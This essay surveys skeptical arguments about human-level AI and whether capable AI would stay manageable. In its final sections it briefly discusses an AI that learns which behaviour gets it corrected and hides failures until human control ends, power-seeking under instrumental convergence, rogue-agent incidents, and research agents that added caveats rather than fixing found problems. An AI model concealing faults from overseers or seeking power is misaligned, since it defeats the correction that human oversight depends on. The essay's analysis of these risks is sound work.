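When an LLM predicts text, it chooses from a fixed list of possible next tokens and can give each one a probability. No such list exists for the next frame of a video. Suppose a car approaches a junction on a windy day. It may turn left or right, and every leaf may move in countless ways. A model that has to produce a single frame, and whose training penalises the average error, does best by blending all these futures, which blurs the picture. LeCun and two colleagues worked on this problem in a 2016 paper. Newer video generators produce sharp pictures, but he says they do it by inventing plausible details. French Tech Journal's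 *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world".

He wants a system to leave the leaves out. His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of it, the encoder, turns an observation *x* into a list of numbers that describes the scene in abstract terms, Enc(*x*). The same is done for *y*, the scene that follows. Another part, the predictor, takes the first description and an action *a*, and tries to arrive at the second. Training reduces the distance between

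Pred(Enc(*x*), *a*) and Enc(*y*)

Because the system never has to redraw the frame, the encoder is free to keep the position of the car and drop the leaves.

Such a system could make perfect but useless predictions if its encoder described every scene with the same list of numbers. Researchers call this collapse. To rule out identical descriptions, one of LeCun's remedies, which he developed with Randall Balestriero, also trains the encoder to spread its descriptions of many different scenes evenly in all directions, like a round cloud that is densest in the middle.

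LeCun uses the term "world model" for a model that predicts the results of actions in this way. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, he says such a model need not explain anything, as long as its predictions are accurate enough and much faster to compute than they would be from first principles. He would like to build one for a jet engine with a thousand sensors, and perhaps eventually for a human cell.

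To act, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level tracks only the distance to Paris and sets a subgoal of reaching the airport. A lower level turns that into going down to the street and taking a taxi. The upper levels can look further ahead because they predict less detail. He says LLM agents, by contrast, go straight from a situation to an action. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action" if the system can't predict what the action will do.

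That description is too simple for current LLM agents, which often write out a plan and its expected results before acting. Blaise Agüera y Arcas would also dispute that a world model has to be built separately, because he thinks learning to predict text already brings general ability. Musser adds that today's LLMs can call on other programs where they are weak. LeCun replies that fluency misleads people. "Much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language," he says in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his company.

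Agüera y Arcas and LeCun can both be largely right. Text describes the world indirectly, but there is so much of it that a model can learn to do most of what people do by writing. Learning from text may still prepare a machine poorly for loading a dishwasher. Agüera y Arcas is describing the range of things a machine can do, while LeCun's remark is about how people think, which a machine might not need to copy.

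The evidence for LeCun's alternative is promising but limited. V-JEPA 2, one of his group's systems, learned from a million hours of unlabeled video, and V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in a video. Robots have also used such models for planning. But a million hours is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so the system is not learning as a child does either. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study by LeCun and Balestriero in which a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds generally, it is a serious argument against relying on size. The study doesn't yet show that a machine with a better picture of the world will act more competently.

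### The teenager and the cat

LeCun often asks why machines that pass the bar exam can't clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do the first time she is asked. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He also says any house cat can plan highly complex actions, far beyond what current robots can do. For LeCun, intelligence is mainly the ability to handle a new task with little or no training, a definition close to ARC Prize's. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised.

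The 20 hours are a little misleading, because at LeCun's own rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, the new driver has already spent 68,000 hours learning how objects move, how far away they are and what other people are likely to do. Evolution also contributed to these abilities. A fairer comparison is with a model that has finished its main training and is then given a new task. Such models can often learn a task from a few examples in their instructions, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. LeCun would presumably agree about the 68,000 hours, since he thinks the teenager spent them building a world model. The example therefore supports his claim about what those years provide, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast people learn from scratch.

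The objection that no robot can keep house, while a person learns the job in an afternoon, combines two complaints. The first is that robots lack human-level performance, which will stop being true when somebody builds one that can do the work. The second is that robots don't learn the way people do, and it would still apply to a robot that needed a million hours of practice before it could clear any table.

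### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people keep expecting human-level AI too soon in large part because of four fallacies.

Mitchell argues that common sense has always been the obstacle to general AI, and that people overlook it when they treat narrow and general intelligence as points on a continuum. They tend to call any impressive machine a first step towards general AI, as they did with Deep Blue, the chess computer, and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon.

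Mitchell put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on the same list. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, which a chess computer can't do. That objection has held up, because GPT-3's successors use the same basic method and do a far wider range of work. GPT-3 therefore looks much more like a first step than Deep Blue did. Mitchell's warning still applies to any single impressive result, which may or may not lead to further progress.

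Mitchell thinks the mental tasks people find easiest are often the hardest to automate. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had suggested the opposite in 2016, when he said AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. People can see what is in a room without effort because the ability evolved over a very long time, and they are not conscious of how complicated it is. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make machines match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is called Moravec's paradox, and LeCun's dinner table is an example of it. Gary Marcus gives another. When DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging of domains, he answered that charades is much harder for a machine because it requires acting,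 language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

The forum response accepts Moravec's paradox but points out that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. That was a good guess for mathematics. In October 2026 LeCun told reporters in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions, because AI is itself software. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect machines' abilities to be very uneven, but only partly a reason to expect machines to be far behind people.

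**The lure of wishful mnemonics.** In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took those names as accurate descriptions. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. By 2021, machines had beaten people on a test called a reading comprehension dataset, and news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But machines can do well on such tests by picking up statistical patterns associated with the right answers, without learning the skill the test is named after.

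This is good advice for reading any claim about AI, including LeCun's. He writes on one slide that V-JEPA "has learned some level of common sense", but the research he cites concerns intuitive physics, which is a small part of what people mean by common sense. "World model" is an ambitious name too. It would also be a fallacy to infer from an exaggerated name that the ability is missing, since a program that fixed people's software would still fix it if it were called G0034.

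Most AI researchers assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Mitchell's example is a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote before his work on power-seeking, in which he estimated how much computing it would take to match the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Mitchell disagrees, citing research on embodied cognition, the view that human thought depends on perception, movement and emotion. For instance, people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors, and the brain structures that control thinking have many connections to those that control the senses and the muscles.

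She uses the same research to argue against Bostrom. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a purely rational intelligence that lacks them.

All this evidence is about people, however. We can learn a good deal from it about human-like thinking, but Carlsmith's estimate and Bostrom's thesis concern what a machine could do by any means. Mitchell suggests a link between human-like thinking and machine ability in a footnote, where she says that machines working alongside people will need the same basic knowledge of the world that people have. That is plausible for a household robot, but for an accounting program it depends on how much knowledge of the world the work requires.

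Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that general intelligence has arrived, reply to the embodiment argument with two examples. They write that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The critic at Daily Nous finds this a poor answer and thinks the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair. The Hawking example is weak. He was able-bodied until early adulthood, so his case shows that a mind can keep working with very little movement, but not that it can develop that way. The alien example is better because it concerns only performance, but it assumes that such an alien could exist.

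Roboticists at Brown University (2026) take a harder line than Mitchell. They compare LLMs to very sophisticated calculators for words, and say Alan Turing was wrong to think that conversation without a body was a sufficient test of intelligence. Mitchell now sounds less sure that intelligence requires a body. In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she says she is "agnostic" on the question, though she thinks having a body certainly makes learning more efficient.

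### An alien intelligence

Mitchell told Riley that making sense of novelty requires one or more world models and the ability to draw analogies, and that she doesn't think LLMs have this capacity yet. She also agrees with LeCun that human intelligence isn't all that general, and she thinks its generality comes more from living among other people than from individual brains. If so, comparing one model with one person may misjudge both, since a person can ask a friend and a model can use a search engine.

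By August she was describing AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which also can't explain what they are thinking. As a warning, she gives the example of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse tapped out the right answers with its hoof, but a psychologist discovered that it was watching the questioner's posture and stopping when he relaxed. It failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Someone who looked only at its correct answers would have concluded that it could do arithmetic.

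The claim that machines are far from human-like thinking is easier to defend than the claim that they can't do certain things. In the abstract of a December 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Mitchell grants that AI has beaten people on many tests of human-like abilities, but says it still struggles "in unhumanlike ways" with real tasks that need the same abilities. A higher test score wouldn't refute this. For the same reason, we can't use Mitchell's point to judge how far machines are from human-level performance, except to the extent that the strange failures continue.

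### Outside the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that such failures will continue, because neural networks handle cases like those in their training well but do badly outside that range. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it returned 1110. A person would have seen from the examples that the rule was to copy the number. The network had learned something that fitted every example equally well, but the part that produced the last digit had been trained only to output 0.

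Modern models are vastly larger and would copy the number correctly, but the weakness may only have moved to rarer cases. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, thinks it is still there. She writes that people who are good at one thing are usually good at similar things, whereas AI systems can be excellent at one problem and fail at another much like it. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Sutskever spent years making LLMs bigger, which makes him an unusually credible critic of them, although the models have improved a great deal since he said this.

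A model trained on nearly all public text could generalise much worse than a person and still do most ordinary work as well as one, because most ordinary work resembles something in that text. Marcus's argument is mainly about human-like learning. It applies to human-level performance to the extent that a job includes unusual cases. It applies strongly to driving, because a car will eventually meet something that was in nobody's training data.

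Joscha Bach's complaint about the amount of text and computing that LLMs consume resembles Marcus's, but Bach objects to the waste whether or not the model fails. He clearly has a point about text. Someone who read for nine hours a day for eighty years would get through about one five-thousandth of the text that LeCun says a model is trained on. But Bach says machines need far more data than an intelligent system should, while LeCun says a child needs as much as a machine does. They can both be right only if what the child sees doesn't count as the same kind of data as text, in which case bytes are a poor unit for comparing the two.

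Bach also sets the standard above human ability, because he expects a truly intelligent system to outperform people after reading less than they do. A machine could fall well short of that and still be fully human-level. The resources it uses matter in a more practical way, because a machine that costs more to run than a person earns will not replace many people, however clever it is.

Ben Goertzel has been using Astra, and finds that it only does faster what he could do on his own. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is rather odd evidence that machines are far from human level, because Goertzel is an accomplished AI researcher and most people couldn't do what he can. His complaint makes more sense if it is about originality at the highest level. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar argument, which IT之家 presents alongside LeCun's. Zahavy holds that LLMs can't replace human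 genius because they don't make creative leaps, and that AI will need to develop physical intuition by practising in simulated worlds before it turns to formulas or code. LeCun's exception for mathematics is a problem for this view, since a new proof has to contain at least one idea that wasn't in the textbooks. Physics may be different if its creative leaps start from a feel for how things move.

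The objection that machines don't keep learning is stronger. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers during training and then normally leave them unchanged, so using the model doesn't change it. A new bookkeeper makes mistakes in her first week, but by her sixth month she knows which client always pays late and which invoices to check twice. An LLM in the same job starts every session as it was on its first day, apart from any notes saved by the software around it. Good notes may be enough for what it needs to know about the clients, but they help less with skills the bookkeeper couldn't put into words, such as noticing that a set of figures looks wrong. This difference from human learning also limits the model's performance, and the limit matters more the longer the job goes on.

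## The case that human-like intelligence cannot be engineered

LeCun expects machines to overcome such limits eventually, but other critics think the gap is permanent. Anyone who fears general AI would welcome that conclusion, which is a reason to check the critics' arguments carefully. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed testing machines by conversation, Turing (1950) used the name "Heads in the Sand" for the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He remarked that people seldom put it so openly, though the feeling affects most who consider the subject. He expected it to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and suggested consolation instead.

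The conclusion that human-like intelligence cannot be engineered could be true even though it is comforting. But an argument for it should calm people only if the argument is sound and rules out what they fear.

Philosophers have long looked to mathematics for such an argument. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing showed a few years later that every computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1959 that a human mathematician can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove, so the mind is not a machine. Turing had already answered this argument in 1950. He replied that nobody had shown people to be free of similar limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that a person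 who finds a question one machine cannot answer has not outdone all machines, since another might answer it correctly.

### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case on skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he attacked the dominant method of the day, which was to program computers with what people know, written down as facts and rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver does it by feel, taking in the hill, the sound of the engine and the lorry in front, and usually can't state a rule that would reproduce what she does. Dreyfus denied that she was still following the beginner's rules unconsciously. He thought more rules wouldn't help, because someone has to judge when each rule applies, and a rule for that would need another rule.

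Turing had already accepted part of this argument. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver can have one rule for a red light and another for a green one, for example, but a fault may show both together. He denied that this separates people from machines, because rules of conduct are instructions that someone can consciously follow, and a machine or a human body can obey laws of nature at every step without having an instruction for every situation.

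Neural networks illustrate this distinction. Every step they compute is arithmetic, but nobody writes them a rule about faulty traffic lights. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he attacked, and the field has mostly moved from writing rules to learning from data. He doubted that networks would do much better, because he thought they could not generalise as people do without bodies and needs like ours. Like Mitchell's argument from embodiment, this is a claim about human-like thinking.

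Dreyfus's argument gave little assurance that even rule-based programs would not outperform people. He had described fairly well how chess masters see a good move, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a different method. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does.

### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding, an objection that would apply even to a program with every human skill. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. The book is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle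 doesn't understand any of the Chinese. He argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their form.

Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The critics think this assumes what he has to prove, since the memorised program might produce an understanding that the English-speaking Searle can't detect. Philosophers still disagree about this.

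Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, made an earlier version of this argument in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing asked what Jefferson would make of a machine that could defend its sonnet under questioning, for instance by explaining that "a spring day" wouldn't scan where the poem had "a summer's day". He thought anyone who demanded direct proof of feeling would also have to doubt that other people have minds.

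Searle argued only that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. He regarded the brain as a kind of machine and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think.

The Chinese room argument offers no reassurance about what a machine might do, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If someone passed in a note in Chinese asking how to break into a bank's computers, the room would return working instructions, provided its rule book were good enough. The bank would lose the same amount of money whether or not anything in the room understood the question.

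### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that engineers cannot build a machine that behaves with human-like intelligence. Their premise is that engineers can give a computer an ability only if they have an adequate mathematical model of it. Engineers can model a rocket because its parts affect each other in fixed ways. Landgrebe and Smith class the mind, like the weather and the economy, as a complex system. Its parts keep changing how they affect each other, it has no fixed boundary, and its behaviour depends on a context that never quite repeats. They argue that machine learning can't supply an adequate model, because the past behaviour of such a system is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. In a conversation, for example,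 each remark can change what the next one means.

Skeptics are right that nobody has equations to predict what a person will say next, but an engineer may not need them. Turing considered a similar objection, that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in steps, and that a tiny error about one nerve impulse can have large effects. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would give for pi, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find the two machines very hard to tell apart. A language model chooses its next word in much the same way, and it only has to produce something a person might say, rather than predict what a particular person would say.

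People also make things they can't model. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language, a claim that became much harder to defend when ChatGPT was released a few months after their book. They could reply that chatbots still fail when the context is really new, which is close to Marcus's complaint. But a general argument about complex systems can't settle how often that happens; it has to be measured.

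If the argument were sound, it would reassure people more than Dreyfus's or Searle's, because Landgrebe and Smith apply it to society too. They argue that no machine could calculate how its plans would affect a complex system of millions of people, so no machine could take control of a society. But Napoleon gained power without a mathematical model of French society, so the lack of such a model doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the same.

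### A theorem about learning to be human

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that the mind is a form of computation, and that a program which behaves like a person therefore exists. It claims to prove that no engineer can find that program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. Turing's reply about pi doesn't work against this argument, because the paper too requires only something that a person might do.

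Their fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has every advantage. She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, at no cost. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, free of errors and bias, from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that people might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situation string, *n*, measures how complex situations can be. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, only a smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

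Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, because her chance of finding one, δ(*n*), only has to meet the same condition.

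Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like in each situation, so a random choice is right 1% of the time. If the program must beat chance by 1/*n*² and *n* = 100, it needs to be right 1.01% of the time. If Ingenia's required chance of finding such a program is also 1/*n*², she is allowed to fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these weak requirements on purpose, because if meeting even these is infeasible, building a convincing artificial person must be harder.

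"Infeasible" here means intractable in the technical sense. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. With *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The proof connects Ingenia's task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples that pair a string *x* with a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some efficient program of at most a given size *k* predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a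 huge family of notoriously difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could use it to solve the puzzle by treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", setting *K* equal to *k*, and running the method. They would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process many times, and keep the program with the best score.

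If a perfect program exists, each run of the method has at least a small chance of finding one that beats a coin toss by a detectable margin. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. If no program of that size beats a coin toss, the method can't return one that does, and testing will reveal this. Either way, the solver almost certainly gets the right answer, and gets it quickly. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does her task. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

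They conclude from it that any AI built in the next few decades or so is at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but differs from people in an exponentially large number of situations. They argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because a feasible way to make and combine the pieces would be a feasible way to make the whole. By 2026 van Rooij was putting it more strongly, saying in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

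### What the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that *D* stands for two different things in the proof. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the definition of Ingenia's task, but any distribution the puzzle supplies when the proof applies her method to Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on the puzzle, in which case the proof yields no contradiction.

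The proof is valid if Ingenia's method has to work on every distribution. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything from examples, which, as Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A model of human chess moves can rule out most conceivable responses in advance because they break the rules. Hard problems also often have easy cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is NP-hard, but delivery companies routinely plan good routes.

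Guerzhoy also shows that every step of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs learn to classify. The proof would therefore imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network did it well in 2012.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. He thinks anyone repairing the proof faces serious barriers. One is that a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and nobody has one. Another is that real learning methods have built-in leanings, known as inductive biases, which may suit the problem. This is why networks designed for images learn them easily, and some design might suit human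 behaviour just as well.

A defender could try to show instead that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, at least in their heads. Most people need pen and paper for a long calculation, and if the training data includes the written steps, the task may become much easier to learn. Without those steps, the task may be hard only because someone has hidden the useful information. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but we can infer little from this about the prospects for AI.

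The low bar also weakens the claim that existing systems fail to reach it. Van Rooij and colleagues point to tests in which AI systems make errors that people don't. These errors show that a system isn't exactly like a person, but the theorem only requires it to do slightly better than random, and a chatbot's replies are far better than random strings of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that today's systems do well only on the simpler ones. But then they need evidence that performance falls to chance, and a list of such errors doesn't provide it.

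A more familiar reply to any claim of impossibility is that evolution produced human brains without an engineer, which shows that matter can be arranged into a human-level intelligence. It isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because evolution didn't have to match a given sample of behaviour, only to produce creatures that survived and reproduced. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to ours. Three of the theorem's six authors had argued with another colleague in 2020 that appealing to evolution doesn't remove hard problems of cognition, but only moves the difficulty to evolution itself.

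Children pose a harder problem for this argument. A child learns to behave like the people around her within about twenty years, from a limited sample of what they do. If the mind is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, so is her learning, and it succeeds on the same distribution that is supposed to be impossible for Ingenia. Evolution has given the child a brain suited to the task, which explains how she can succeed even though no method can learn everything. But this also means that the difficulty depends heavily on where the learner starts, and the theorem doesn't establish whether engineers can find a good enough starting point.

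Even a repaired theorem would not settle most of the question of whether AI is dangerous. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like or human-level" minds as if one proof covered both, but their definition measures only likeness to people. A machine can be powerful without copying human thought, as the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 suggest. Turing recognized this limitation in his own test. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". A program that found every security flaw in a national power grid in one afternoon would fail at that task by Ingenia's standard, because no person could have done it.

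## The case that capable AI would remain manageable

A program that can find every flaw in a power grid is worrying whether or not it thinks like a person. So anyone who expects to keep such programs under control needs an argument that addresses the danger itself.

### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Primates that rose in their group tended to leave more offspring, so people inherited ambition along with large brains, but nobody selects language models for social rank. LeCun's usual example is the orangutan, which is clever but lives mostly alone and has no interest in ruling other orangutans. Pinker thinks people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence, which he considers only the ability to find means to an end.

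Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because his argument about instrumental convergence requires only that a machine have a goal that power would help it achieve. Pinker and LeCun respond well to films about resentful robots, but they don't address Bostrom's argument.

The argument from evolution has another weakness. LLMs learn from text written by humans, who did evolve ambition, and they reproduce much human behaviour that nobody selected them for. This doesn't show that LLMs have human motives, but a machine can clearly come to act as if it had them without evolving.

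LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet aircraft. In a 2024 post, he imagined someone in 1925 demanding to know how to control planes that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had built a turbojet yet. Jets became safe through decades of testing and small corrections, without a general recipe for safety.

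The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) makes a similar point about horses. People have worked with them for thousands of years, though horses are much stronger than people and have their own desires, without any formal proof about their behavior. Brooks also doubts that a hostile superintelligence could take anyone by surprise. He expects merely grumpy machines to come first, then belligerent ones that are less intelligent than a superintelligence, and people to adapt along the way.

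The history of jets also shows that this method depends on people being able to notice failures and study them afterwards. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean and tested another Comet's fuselage in a water tank, raising and lowering the pressure until the metal failed from fatigue. An AI that had learned which behaviour gets it corrected might seem pleasant at every stage of Brooks's progression, and after a failure that ended human control, nobody would be able to fix the next model. British authorities also grounded the Comet, so the comparison gives little support to the view that careful engineering makes restrictions unnecessary.

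LeCun is probably right about faults that show up early and do limited damage, but he goes much further. In October 2026 he said he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), and he blamed the year's incidents with rogue agents on badly designed test environments.

### Limits to self-improvement

How many chances engineers get depends partly on how fast machines improve. François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that Good was wrong to treat intelligence as something inside a single brain or machine. He thinks ability also depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and other people, so someone born with Einstein's brain 20,000 years ago would not have discovered relativity.

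No single person could have built modern AI, which took thousands of people decades of work with computers, journals and software that others had made. Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that civilisation has been improving its own tools for thinking for centuries without an intelligence explosion. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he sees only roughly steady progress, because the easy discoveries in a field run out and larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination. If AI research works the same way, each improvement will take more work than the last.

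But a chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a human child and doesn't learn to read, because surroundings help only a brain that can use them. The record of science doesn't settle the matter either, because scientists had the same kind of brain throughout. Nobody has seen what happens when the researchers improve every year, or when a laboratory can copy its best researcher ten thousand times in an afternoon. Chollet has a strong argument against a lone program outgrowing the world overnight, but an AI company with data centres, customers and suppliers already has most of the surroundings he thinks intelligence needs.

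Brooks warns against assuming that whatever has been doubling will keep doubling. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate, an iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best one that year had 128. Customers had room for all their music and stopped paying for more. Other trends stop at a physical limit, and some were never exponential. Brooks puts the success of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, in this last group. He calls it an isolated event that took thirty years of work and says it gives no basis for predicting when the next one will come.

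His warning about trends still holds, but one of his reasons for calm is out of date. In 2017 he wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, wrote that AI was producing practically all the code at many companies.

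### How much AI research machines now do

AI is software, so some AI research is already partly automated. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as people using new tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the first view in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he says he has reluctantly come to believe that machines will automate AI research from end to end. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within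 a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories presumably don't expect diminishing returns alone to slow that development enough.

Anthropic has published a chart that sorts its own AI development work by level of automation. Narayanan expects the share at level four to approach 100%. Level five, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He doesn't think even full automation of tasks would set off an explosion, and he cites software engineering as a precedent. When AI took over writing code, many people expected an enormous increase in software and the end of the profession. Companies now release software moderately faster, but it is unclear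 how much better off users are, and programmers still have jobs.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a clear right answer. They had agents work for six days on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that no model could have seen the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, extra computing power and web access, according to R&D World. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both outright.

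The agents thought of directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automatic reviews found problems, many of which the human reviewers also raised later, the agents mostly added caveats. They also stopped early, with more than half the money unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had done the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that some members of their team are known for a particular position in this debate. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, it fits with AI's success in mathematics, because programs can check whether a proof is correct but not yet whether a research direction is worth a month's work.

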